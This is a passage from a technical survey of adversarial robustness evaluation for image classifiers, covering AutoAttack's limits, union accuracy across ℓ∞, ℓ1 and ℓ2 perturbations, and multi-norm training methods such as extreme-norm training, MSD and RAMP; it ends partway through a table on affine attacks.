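Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic tool can evaluate every defence, because for any fixed attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Designers can do this by accident. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a defence that combined several networks and applied an exponential and a logarithm one after the other. The two operations cancel mathematically, but rounding made the gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the redundant operations, switched to a better loss and ran PGD several times against each wrong class, which brought accuracy below 5%.

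Square Attack gives AutoAttack some protection against broken gradients, but it is much weaker than a working gradient attack. On Wang and Zhang's network, Square Attack alone left 66.77% accuracy, almost exactly the inflated figure they had published. If a defence disables the other three attacks, AutoAttack's estimate is no better than Square Attack's.

The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence shows that a high AutoAttack score can mislead even when other evidence seems to support it. The defence's accuracy under AutoAttack was high but not implausibly so, and attacks on it produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class. Researchers had previously seen such changes in robust networks, which suggested that the attacks were following useful gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* nevertheless found gradient masking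 and concluded that the defence isn't highly robust to worst-case changes. Recognisable changes are therefore weak evidence that an evaluation is sound. The paper compares the defence to ME-Net, which also produced interpretable changes but had little robustness under adaptive attacks.

### Best known accuracy on the leaderboard

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, stronger evaluations have found little that AutoAttack missed. RobustBench lists the AutoAttack accuracy of each network alongside the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has found. In 2021, the top three networks for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 had these figures:

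| Rank | AutoAttack | Best known | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.58% | 66.56% | 0.02 points |
| 2 | 65.88% | 65.87% | 0.01 points |
| 3 | 64.64% | 64.58% | 0.06 points |

On a test set of 10,000 pictures, these differences amount to one to six pictures. The networks' designers got the lower figures by running AutoAttack plus another gradient attack that targets each wrong class in turn. That attack resembles targeted APGD, so it might miss the same adversarial examples. The small differences show that more searching of the same kind finds little, but a different kind of attack could still find more.

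The gap was much larger for the network of Xiao and colleagues. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, the network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. This case led them to add a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. In 2021, this network was the only one on the leaderboard with the warning. The warning can detect masked gradients only if Square Attack succeeds where the other attacks fail, so a defence that resists all four attacks won't trigger it.

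Croce and Hein call AutoAttack "the minimal test for any new defense" and say it is not the ultimate attack. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to attack the networks on the leaderboard, partly to discourage designers from building defences that only do well against AutoAttack. They still disagree with Tramèr and colleagues about emphasis. Tramèr and colleagues want papers to concentrate on adaptive attacks and move standard-attack results to an appendix. Croce and colleagues put the standard result first because it lets them compare many networks in the same way, and they add adaptive results where they exist.

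## Measuring one model against several norms at once

AutoAttack searches one norm at one radius, so a high score is weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of change. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2022) tested a large CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ changes, one of the most robust then available. Its accuracy on 1,000 test images was 65.6% under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and 66.9% under ℓ2 changes of 0.5, but 8.1% under ℓ1 changes of 12, and its union accuracy was also 8.1%.

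Even the networks with higher ℓ∞ accuracy had low union accuracy. The five ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks in that comparison ranged from 50.9% to 65.6% under ℓ∞, but their union accuracies were all between 5.0% and 10.8%.

### The procedure

To measure union accuracy, an evaluator fixes a radius for each norm, runs an aggregate attack in each norm on the same images, and counts the images that the model still classifies correctly under every attack. Some researchers run the full AutoAttack ensemble in each norm. Croce and Hein used only its two APGD attacks, because they had to test very large networks in three norms and had found those two attacks accurate enough on adversarially trained networks.

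Union accuracy depends on the radius chosen for every norm, so it means little unless the radii are given. Publishing the accuracy under each norm also helps, because it shows which kind of change lowers accuracy the most.

### When a second norm adds anything

If one allowed set lies inside another, their union is the larger set. Whether this happens depends on the radii. On CIFAR-10, changes within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 have an ℓ1 norm of at most 96.4, so an ℓ1 set with a radius of 96.4 or more contains them all. An ℓ1 set with a radius of 8/255 or less lies inside the ℓ∞ set. At ℓ1 radii between these values, including the usual 12, each set contains changes that the other lacks.

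Adding ℓ2 to these two norms raises a similar question, because a small enough ℓ2 ball (the set of all changes up to a given ℓ2 length) fits inside the union of the other two. To find the limit, look for the shortest change that reaches the edge of both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 sets. At least one coordinate has to move by 8/255, which is eight brightness levels. The ℓ1 size has to reach 12, and the shortest way to use up the rest of that total is to spread it evenly. Each of the other 3,071 coordinates then moves by 0.0039, or about one brightness level. The ℓ2 length of this change is

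√(0.0314² + 11.97²/3071) ≈ 0.22.

Every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.2 already satisfies the ℓ∞ limit or the ℓ1 limit. Adding an ℓ2 test with radius 0.2 would therefore not change the threat model, but the usual radius of 0.5 extends it.

The union of the three balls is also not convex, although each ball is. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The ℓ∞ limit allows a change that raises every coordinate by 8/255, and the ℓ1 limit allows one that raises twelve coordinates from 0 to 1. Halfway between these two changes, the twelve coordinates rise by about 0.52 and the rest by about 0.016. This midpoint has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.52, an ℓ2 norm of 2.0 and an ℓ1 norm of 54, so it exceeds all three limits.

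PGD's projection works well on a convex set, but a union of norm balls is generally not convex. The nearest allowed point may lie in either of two balls, and an attack that ends up in one may never reach a better point in the other. Evaluators avoid this problem by searching each ball separately.

### Why two norms can cover a third

The convex hull of the union is the set of all weighted averages of allowed changes, including the halfway point just described. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull has a radius of about 0.61, nearly three times the 0.22 for the union. The larger radius is the relevant one for a linear classifier.

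A linear classifier with two classes computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and chooses a class by its sign. Call the distance between this sum and zero the margin m, and let w₁, …, w_d be the weights. The most damaging change in each norm reduces the margin by

- ε∞ · Σ|wᵢ| under ℓ∞, because every coordinate moves by the full radius
- ε₁ · max|wᵢ| under ℓ1, because the whole budget goes to the coordinate with the largest weight
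- ε₂ · √(Σwᵢ²) under ℓ2.

If the classifier resists both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 change, then Σ|wᵢ| is less than m/ε∞ and max|wᵢ| is less than m/ε₁. Since Σwᵢ² can't exceed max|wᵢ| · Σ|wᵢ|, it is less than m²/(ε₁ε∞). The classifier therefore also resists every ℓ2 change up to a length of

√(ε₁ε∞) = √(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.614.

Croce and Hein's exact formula for the hull also gives 0.614 at these radii, although their paper prints 0.6178. The usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is smaller, so a linear classifier that is robust to attacks in the other two norms needs no separate ℓ2 training or testing.

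The proof fails for a neural network because most image classifiers are linear only within small regions of the input space, with different weights in each region. A change of length 0.5 may cross many regions, so a network could classify every input in either ball correctly and still misclassify one in the gap between them. The guaranteed radius for a network is therefore only 0.22, the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the union.

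In practice networks have behaved more like the linear case. Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, with each of several pairs of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 radii, from 16/255 with 6 to 4/255 with 24. They kept the product of the two radii constant, so the largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull stayed about the same size while the largest one inside the union grew more than threefold. The networks had similar accuracies under ℓ2 attacks at every attack radius, apart from small drops that went with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. These accuracies should have differed a lot if the union determined ℓ2 robustness.

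### Training against several norms

Croce and Hein used this geometry to design extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), which trains for union accuracy with relatively little computation. The method attacks each batch of training pictures under either ℓ∞ or ℓ1, never ℓ2, and chooses the norm at random with probabilities proportional to the network's recent error rates. If the network fails on 92% of pictures under ℓ1 and 52% under ℓ∞, for example, each batch has a 64% chance of getting an ℓ1 attack.

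Older methods use all three norms. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two of them, MAX and AVG. MAX attacks every training image in each norm and trains on the version with the highest loss, while AVG trains on all the versions. Madaan and colleagues attack each batch in one norm, chosen at random from the three. Multi steepest descent (MSD), from Maini and colleagues, compares steps in all three norms within a single attack.

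Croce and Hein started from a ResNet-18 trained only against ℓ∞ changes and trained it for three more epochs (passes through the training data) with each method. The radii were 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, and the figures for each method are averages over five runs:

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
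| + random norm | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| + AVG | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| + MAX | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| + MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| + extreme norms | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

Three epochs of extreme-norm training raised union accuracy by 34.5 points but lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 3.8 points and on unaltered images by 1.0. Although the extra training included no ℓ2 attacks, accuracy under ℓ2 rose by 8.3 points, to about the level reached by the methods that trained on them.

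The table also shows that the extra training changed which attacks limit union robustness. Before it, 40.4% of the test images survived the ℓ∞ attacks but failed under another norm. Afterwards, 2.1% did. Nearly all the remaining failures are images on which an ℓ∞ attack succeeds, so further gains have to come mostly from ℓ∞ robustness.

MAX, MSD and extreme norms are too close to rank, since their union accuracies differ by less than half a point and have standard deviations of up to 0.8 points between runs. They differ more clearly in training time, with MAX taking almost three times as long per epoch because it runs three attacks on every image. Its ℓ2 attacks seem mostly unnecessary. When Croce and Hein recorded which attack gave the highest loss during MAX training, it was usually ℓ∞, less often ℓ1 and almost never ℓ2.

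When networks were trained fully from random weights, the methods that need more computation had a small advantage. MAX reached a union accuracy of 44.0% and MSD 43.9%, compared with 42.4% for extreme norms. Networks trained from scratch against a single norm reached only 22.1% for ℓ1, 20.9% for ℓ2 and 6.3% for ℓ∞. Most published defences train against ℓ∞, which on this evidence is the worst choice of single norm for union accuracy.

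### Why robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ1 can conflict

Every method in the table lost some ℓ∞ accuracy to gain ℓ1 accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh proved that on some data no classifier can avoid such a trade-off. Their example has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, which are equally common. Each input contains two kinds of evidence about its label:

- one strong feature x₀, which equals y with some fixed probability, such as 95%, and −y otherwise
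- d weak features x₁, …, x_d, each of which is y · η plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

A weak feature with η = 0.03 is almost useless alone, but the sum of 10,000 such features averages 300 for one class and −300 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100. A classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class. This moves the average of the sum from 300 to −300, so the classifier is almost always wrong. An ℓ1 attacker with a radius of 2 can move the sum by only 2, which has almost no effect. A classifier that uses only the strong feature, x₀, has the opposite weakness. It keeps 95% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attacker because shifting x₀ by 0.06 can't change its sign, but the ℓ1 attacker can use its full radius to change x₀ from 1 to −1 and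 fool the classifier every time.

Theorem 1 in the paper rules out any classifier that usefully combines both kinds of evidence. For an ℓ∞ radius of 2η and an ℓ1 radius of 2, every classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two kinds of attack, so none does better than always answering +1.

The proof uses two attacks that produce the same distribution of inputs from opposite labels. The ℓ∞ attacker takes an input with label +1 and shifts its weak features. The ℓ1 attacker takes an input with label −1 and reverses its strong feature. Both results have a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1, so the classifier can't tell them apart. If it predicts +1 on 70% of these inputs, it is right 70% of the time under the ℓ∞ attack and 30% of the time under the ℓ1 attack. The same holds with the labels swapped. The accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up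 to exactly 100%, and stronger attacks can only lower the total.

Since union accuracy is never higher than the average over the two attacks, it can't exceed 50% either.

The theorem depends heavily on the radii, which are just large enough for each attacker to completely reverse one kind of evidence. Tramèr and Boneh describe other settings of the same problem in which only a non-linear classifier can resist the union of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes. They also warn that this kind of data is much simpler than real images. The result shows that a conflict between the norms can come from the data rather than from poor training, but it doesn't measure the conflict on CIFAR-10.

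The CIFAR-10 experiments suggest a moderate trade-off between robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. With radii of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for ℓ1, a network trained only against ℓ∞ kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, and one trained only against ℓ1 kept 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks. If a single network could match both, its union accuracy could be as high as 66.2%. Training against both norms reached 61.1% with the MAX method and 59.4% with AVG.

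Part of that gap may come from poor generalisation. The networks trained with MAX and AVG reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures, so they had enough capacity to fit them. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised pictures because they couldn't find features that resist both kinds of change. If so, more data might help, a possibility that the theorem's example doesn't allow for.

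They found a similar conflict between robustness to ℓ∞ changes and robustness to small rotations and shifts. On MNIST, two networks each trained against one kind of attack kept 91.4% and 94.6% accuracy under that attack, but the best network trained against both had a union accuracy of 83.8%.

### Masked gradients on MNIST

The union of ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 on MNIST turned out much worse, and gradient attacks alone would have hidden how much. Tramèr and Boneh used radii of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2. They attacked each network with gradient attacks and with attacks that use only the network's decisions. The latter included the Pointwise Attack for ℓ1 and the Boundary Attack, which follows the decision boundary, for ℓ2. The table shows part of the results, with union accuracy under all eight attacks in the last column:

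| Trained against | ℓ1, gradient attack | ℓ1, Pointwise | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ2, Boundary | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 66.9% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 14.0% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 | 78.6% | 91.6% | 53.0% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 70.4% | 89.7% | 74.7% | 81.7% | 0.4% |
| All three (MAX) | 72.1% | 69.6% | 75.7% | 59.7% | 52.4% |

Gradient attacks did more damage than decision-based attacks on the networks trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2, as expected when gradients are useful. On the ℓ∞-trained network, decision-based attacks did more damage, by more than 50 points. An evaluator who ran only PGD would conclude that this network is more robust to ℓ2 perturbations than the ℓ2-trained network, with 78.1% accuracy against 74.7%. Combining all three ℓ2 attacks shows that its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks is at most 11.3%.

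The thresholds in the network's first layer cause gradient masking under ℓ1 and ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞. In the network that Tramèr and Boneh examined, the main first-layer units switch on at brightness values of 0.3 and 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white, so an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.3 can raise black pixels only to 0.3 and lower white ones only to 0.7. Hardly any units switch on or off as a result, and the loss stays smooth enough for PGD to work. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few black pixels well past 0.3, but has no gradient to identify which ones to change.

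Training against all three norms didn't remove the problem. The MAX and AVG networks learned the same thresholds, which helped them against ℓ∞ attacks and blocked the ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient attacks used to train them. Each gradient attack alone left the MAX network with at least 70% accuracy. All eight attacks together left it with 52.4% and the AVG network with 49.9%. Combining norms explains some of this drop, but masking also contributes, because the Boundary Attack alone lowered accuracy by 12 points more than the stronger of the two ℓ2 gradient attacks.

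The specialists' results would allow a union accuracy of up to 71.8% if the norms didn't conflict. The shortfall of about 19 points is nearly four times the one on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that better results on MNIST need something other than training on gradient attacks, such as computationally intensive gradient-free attacks or certified methods.

The case is a reason to include a gradient-free attack in every norm, even for adversarially trained networks, because a network trained against one norm can have useful gradients in that norm and masked gradients in the others. Running only the two APGD attacks seems reasonable on CIFAR-10, where Croce and Hein had checked this shortcut, but the case is evidence against using it on MNIST.

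### Recent union accuracies

The large network from the start of this section reached a union accuracy of 51.2% after three epochs of extreme-norm training, up from 8.1%. Croce and Hein called this the best reported result on CIFAR-10 at the time. They also gave the first results for ImageNet, using radii of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1.

Jiang and Singh (2024) improved on these figures in *RAMP*. They had noticed that a network trained against ℓ∞ loses much of its ℓ∞ robustness after one epoch of ℓ1 training. RAMP makes an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 version of each training picture and trains on the one with the higher loss, much like MAX with two norms. For pictures the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, an extra loss term pulls its predictions for the ℓ1 version towards those for the ℓ∞ version. RAMP can also mix in the parts of non-adversarial training updates that point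 in roughly the same direction as the adversarial ones.

Jiang and Singh ran AutoAttack on all the test pictures in each dataset. They compared RAMP with their own results for extreme-norm training, which sometimes differ from those that Croce and Hein had published:

| Network | Radii (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | Extreme norms, Croce and Hein | Extreme norms, Jiang and Singh | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 51.2% | 51.6% | 53.3% |
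| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 4/255, 2, 255 | 26.7% | 23.4% | 29.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255, 2, 255 | 21.7% | 17.8% | 20.9% |

The CIFAR-10 network, which was trained with extra data, gains about two points over either set of earlier figures. The ImageNet gains are less certain. On XCiT-S, RAMP beats extreme-norm training by 5.7 points in Jiang and Singh's comparison but by only 2.4 points against the older figure, and on ResNet-50 the older figure is higher than RAMP's. The two teams attacked the networks differently, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Stronger attacks can't explain all of it, because on XCiT-S Jiang and Singh measured higher ℓ∞ accuracy than Croce and Hein (38.1% against 36.4%) but lower ℓ1 accuracy (23.8% against 28.4%). The trained networks probably differed too.

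Changing the radii has a much larger effect than changing the training method. The next table gives union accuracies for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The last column comes from Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, who added a term to RAMP's loss that discourages correlations between the network's weights:

| Radii (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | Extreme norms | MAX | RAMP | RAMP with S2O | Weakest norm |
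|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 42.4% | 44.0% | 44.6% | – | ℓ∞ |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 55.4% | 56.4% | 59.1% | 59.9% | ℓ1 |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 25.5% | 35.6% | 37.1% | 37.5% | ℓ2 |

The bottom row is a good test of the geometric argument for extreme-norm training. With these ℓ∞ and ℓ1 radii, the convex hull covers ℓ2 changes only up to 0.61, far short of 1.5. As the argument predicts, the network trained without ℓ2 attacks is much weaker against them, with 25.5% accuracy compared with 35.7% for MAX. In the middle row, the hull covers ℓ2 changes only up to about 0.31, less than the tested 0.5, yet extreme-norm training still matches MAX under ℓ2, with 64.1% against 63.6%. The hull radius is therefore a useful guide to ℓ2 robustness in networks, but a small shortfall doesn't necessarily reduce it.

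Several of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. RAMP reached 44.6% with a stronger setting of its extra loss term than Jiang and Singh normally use. With the normal setting it reached 44.0%, the same as MAX. The gains from S2O are 0.8 and 0.4 points. Repeated RAMP runs at the usual radii had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points, and Jin and colleagues give only one figure for each pair of settings. Neither of their results uses the usual radii, so the 59.9% doesn't replace RAMP's 53.3% as a record, even though it is higher and comes from a smaller network.

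Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, try to avoid the compromise between norms by giving one network several specialised parts. They start with two trained networks, one robust to ℓ1 and the other to ℓ∞, and treat each network's weights as a point in a high-dimensional space. They then train a curve between the two points so that the networks along it resist attacks in all three norms as well as possible. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, networks near each end did best against that end's norm, while ℓ2 robustness peaked in between, which fits the idea that ℓ2 is an intermediate case.

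The final network has several versions of some layers, taken from different points on the curve, and a small router chooses which version of each to use for a given image. Zhang and Wang report union accuracies higher than the best competing method by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points on a 100-class version of ImageNet. They compare against MSD and one earlier curve-based method, but not RAMP.

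An attacker can also target the router, since a change that sends the picture to the wrong specialist may succeed even if the right specialist would have resisted it. Zhang and Wang reduce this risk by leaving out any network on the curve that is too weak in its worst norm. The network's outputs can also jump when the router changes its choice, and such jumps in earlier defences gave gradient attacks misleading gradients. Gains of about two points would be more convincing if they held up under an adaptive attack on the router.

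### What certified methods guarantee

All these union accuracies are upper bounds, because the attack search in each of the three norms can miss errors. Certified methods give a lower bound. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) defines union certified accuracy as the share of pictures for which a verifier can prove that no change in any of the allowed sets leads to an error. The proof covers every attack within those sets, including ones not yet invented, but it doesn't cover larger radii, other norms or pictures outside the test set.

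Interval bound propagation, a simple verifier, replaces each input coordinate with the range of values it could take and computes the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the image is certified.

The ranges are usually wider than necessary because the verifier treats units as independent even when they aren't. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the correct class's lead equals the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The lead is always 0.1, so the classifier never makes an error. But the verifier combines the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second and gets 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, so it can't certify the picture, although the picture is robust. Better verifiers compute narrower ranges but need more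 computing time.

Certified robustness transfers between norms about as poorly as measured robustness does. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, Jiang and colleagues found that a network trained for ℓ∞ certificates had only 6.0% certified accuracy under ℓ2, and a network trained for ℓ2 certificates had none under ℓ∞. They therefore adapted MAX, AVG-style and random-norm training to certified training for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together, and added a term similar to the one in RAMP. Their best union certified accuracy is 32.0% on MNIST, 25.8% on CIFAR-10 and 10.6% on TinyImageNet. These results can't be compared directly with RAMP's 53.3% because they span several choices of radii and the training leaves out ℓ1.

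Their training method uses approximations that don't themselves give valid bounds. This doesn't weaken the certificates, because the verifier checks the finished network separately.

In 2020, Croce and Hein used the geometry of the convex hull to obtain guarantees for every ℓp norm with p of at least 1, but only for small networks and fairly small radii. Nandi and colleagues certified several norms with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Its guarantee holds only with high probability because it relies on random samples, and classifying so many copies takes a lot of computation.

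## Attacks that search or mix several kinds of perturbation in one run

Evaluators usually measure union accuracy by running a separate attack for each norm, and each attack stays within that norm's allowed set. An ℓ1 attack therefore never passes through a point that only the ℓ∞ limit allows, even if that route leads to a better ℓ1 perturbation. Maini and colleagues call such attacks myopic. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) searches all the sets in one run, but every perturbation it finds still satisfies at least one of the limits. Other attacks add two kinds of perturbation together, and the result can violate every limit.

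### Multi steepest descent, step by step

Because a union of norm balls isn't convex, MSD projects onto each ball separately and compares the results:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
2. For each norm, take that norm's PGD step from the current picture and project the result onto that norm's allowed set.
3. Run the network on the three candidates and keep the one with the highest loss.
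4. Repeat from there.

Suppose the current loss is 1.20 and the three steps give these results:

| Candidate | Loss |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ step, projected onto the ℓ∞ set | 1.46 |
| ℓ2 step, projected onto the ℓ2 set | 1.31 |
| ℓ1 step, projected onto the ℓ1 set | 1.52 |

MSD keeps the ℓ1 candidate and computes all three steps again from that image, regardless of which norm was chosen before. A separate ℓ∞ attack would have continued from the image with a loss of 1.46.

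On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues ran 50 iterations with step sizes of 0.003 for ℓ∞, 0.02 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ1. These sizes influence which norm's step raises the loss most. If the loss is approximately linear, the first ℓ∞ step raises it by 0.003 times the sum of all 3,072 gradient magnitudes. The ℓ1 step, which they divided among the 5 to 20 coordinates with the largest gradient magnitudes, raises it by the average of those magnitudes. The ℓ1 step therefore raises the loss more than the ℓ∞ step only if that average is more than about nine times the average over all coordinates. Maini and colleagues found that they could correct a bias towards one norm by adjusting the relative step sizes, but the same adjustment didn't help MAX or AVG, the two training methods that run a separate attack in each norm.

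Croce and Hein ran MSD training with different step sizes and found that the attack selected the ℓ∞ step most often, the ℓ1 step three to four times less often and the ℓ2 step almost never.

Switching norms is easiest early in a run. One ℓ∞ step of 0.003 on every coordinate has an ℓ1 norm of 9.2 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.17, so it lies inside all three sets. A second step in the same direction takes the perturbation outside the ℓ1 set, and a fourth takes it outside the ℓ2 set.

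Later in the run, switching norms undoes most of the change the attack has built up. If the change has reached the ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 on every coordinate, an ℓ1 step might raise ten of these coordinates by another 0.1. Projecting onto the ℓ1 set then subtracts 0.026 from every coordinate, which leaves 0.104 on those ten and less than 0.004 on the rest. Because this removes nearly nine tenths of the change on the other 3,062 coordinates, the candidate's loss will probably be lower than before. MSD compares candidates after a single step, so it would reject this one even if further ℓ1 steps would have eventually produced a higher loss.

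MSD can therefore miss adversarial examples that separate runs find. Suppose the network makes an error once the loss exceeds 1. In three steps, a separate ℓ∞ run reaches losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, while a separate ℓ1 run reaches 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1. Keeping the worse of the two results finds the error. MSD takes the ℓ∞ step first, because 0.4 is higher than 0.2, and may then follow the ℓ∞ run to 0.8, missing the error. On another image, MSD could find an error that both separate runs miss, because it can pass through points that neither of them can reach.

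MSD needs less computation than three separate PGD runs of the same length, one per norm. Each MSD iteration takes one backward pass, whose gradient is used for all three steps, and three forward passes to compare the candidates. These four passes count as four queries, while PGD uses two per iteration in one norm and six in three norms. Over 50 iterations, MSD uses 200 queries per image and the separate runs use 300. Only the separate runs give an accuracy for each norm.

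### Training with MSD

Maini and colleagues designed MSD to generate adversarial examples for training. To measure robustness, they used 15 separate attacks: four for ℓ∞, eight for ℓ2 and three for ℓ1. They attacked the first 1,000 test pictures and gave most of the attacks ten restarts. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, they found:

| Trained against | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
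|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All three (MAX) | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three (AVG) | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All three (MSD) | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The MSD network's union accuracy is only one point below its accuracy in its weakest norm, ℓ∞, so the other attacks cause errors on few of the images it classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attacks. The gap is 4.5 points for the MAX network. The ℓ1-trained network resists little more than the attack used to train it. Its accuracy is 69.1% under ℓ1 PGD but 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack.

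Maini and colleagues tried to give the older methods, MAX and AVG, a fair chance by testing many settings and training the final CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, which gave better results than 0.5.

MSD's lead was larger on MNIST. At radii of 0.3, 2 and 10, its union accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG. This was partly because the MSD network had less gradient masking. The AVG network kept 66.5% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD but only 45.4% under the Pointwise Attack, while the MSD network kept about 70% under both. The MSD network also had fewer of the first-layer thresholds that hide useful gradients.

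MSD was also easier to tune. Maini and colleagues compared settings on MNIST using a smaller test of three PGD attacks and the Pointwise Attack. About 40% of the MSD runs reached a union accuracy above 50%, while only 10% of the MAX runs got above 40%.

The same MNIST network also scored 65.2% when Maini and colleagues used fewer attacks and no restarts, to match the tests Tramèr and Boneh had run on their own networks. The choice of attacks therefore accounts for 6.8 points. In this matched test, the MSD network was still 12.8 points ahead of Tramèr and Boneh's best, though on CIFAR-10, at their smaller radii, the lead was only 2.1 points.

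### The results under stronger attacks

In 2021, Croce and Hein lowered the MSD network's ℓ1 accuracy to 46.5%, which already showed that a union accuracy of 47.0% was too high. The AVG network's ℓ1 accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 54.0% to 46.8%.

The following year, Croce and Hein attacked the MSD network in all three norms and measured a union accuracy of 41.4%. They attribute the 5.6-point drop to their stronger attacks, though some of it may also come from their ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which is about 5% larger than 0.03.

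The networks that they trained from random weights allow a fairer comparison of the methods, because they share one architecture and similar settings:

| Training | Union accuracy, Maini and colleagues | Union accuracy, retrained by Croce and Hein |
|---|---|---|
| MSD | 47.0% | 43.9% |
| AVG | 40.6% | 40.1% |
| MAX | 34.9% | 44.0% |

The retrained MAX network did better than the original even though it faced stronger attacks. The original network's low score in the first comparison therefore reflects how Maini and colleagues trained it, not an inherent weakness in taking the worst of three separate attacks. Croce and Hein also used both methods to fine-tune networks already robust to a single norm. MAX was one point ahead when the starting network was robust to ℓ2, and the two methods tied when it was robust to ℓ1.

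On CIFAR-10, MSD's advantage over MAX is mainly that it needs less computation. MSD's larger lead on MNIST has more support, because part of it comes from avoiding masked gradients, but the evidence comes from Maini and colleagues' own tests. Both teams measured robustness with separate attacks in each norm, so their results don't show whether one MSD run finds more adversarial examples than three separate runs. An evaluator therefore has no clear reason to replace the separate runs with MSD.

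### Mixtures of two norms

An attacker can also combine two kinds of change in the same picture. Tramèr and Boneh define an affine attack, which makes a change of the form

r = β · r₁ + (1 − β) · r₂,

where r₁ comes from one allowed set, r₂ comes from the other, and β is between 0 and 1. The two kinds of change share a single budget. With β = 0.25, for example, the attacker may use a quarter of the ℓ1 radius and three quarters of the ℓ∞ radius. The attacker can choose a different β for each picture, and setting β to 0 or 1 gives an ordinary attack of one kind.

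For two norm balls, these mixtures make up the convex hull of the union. Most of the hull lies outside the union at the usual radii, so an affine attacker has many more changes to choose from. But Tramèr and Boneh prove that the extra changes don't help against a linear classifier. Suppose the worst ℓ∞ change lowers such a classifier's margin on a picture by 1.0 and the worst ℓ1 change lowers it by 0.8. An even mixture lowers it by 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The damage from a mixture is a weighted average of the two amounts, so it can't exceed the larger one. The proof also covers any network that is linear throughout both balls around each picture.

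A non-linear classifier can lose more. Tramèr and Boneh show this with the two-class data from their proof about ℓ∞ and ℓ1, in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. They choose slightly different radii and build a classifier that adds up two kinds of evidence:

| Attack | Strong feature | Weak features, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| ℓ∞ | 3 | −2 | 1 |
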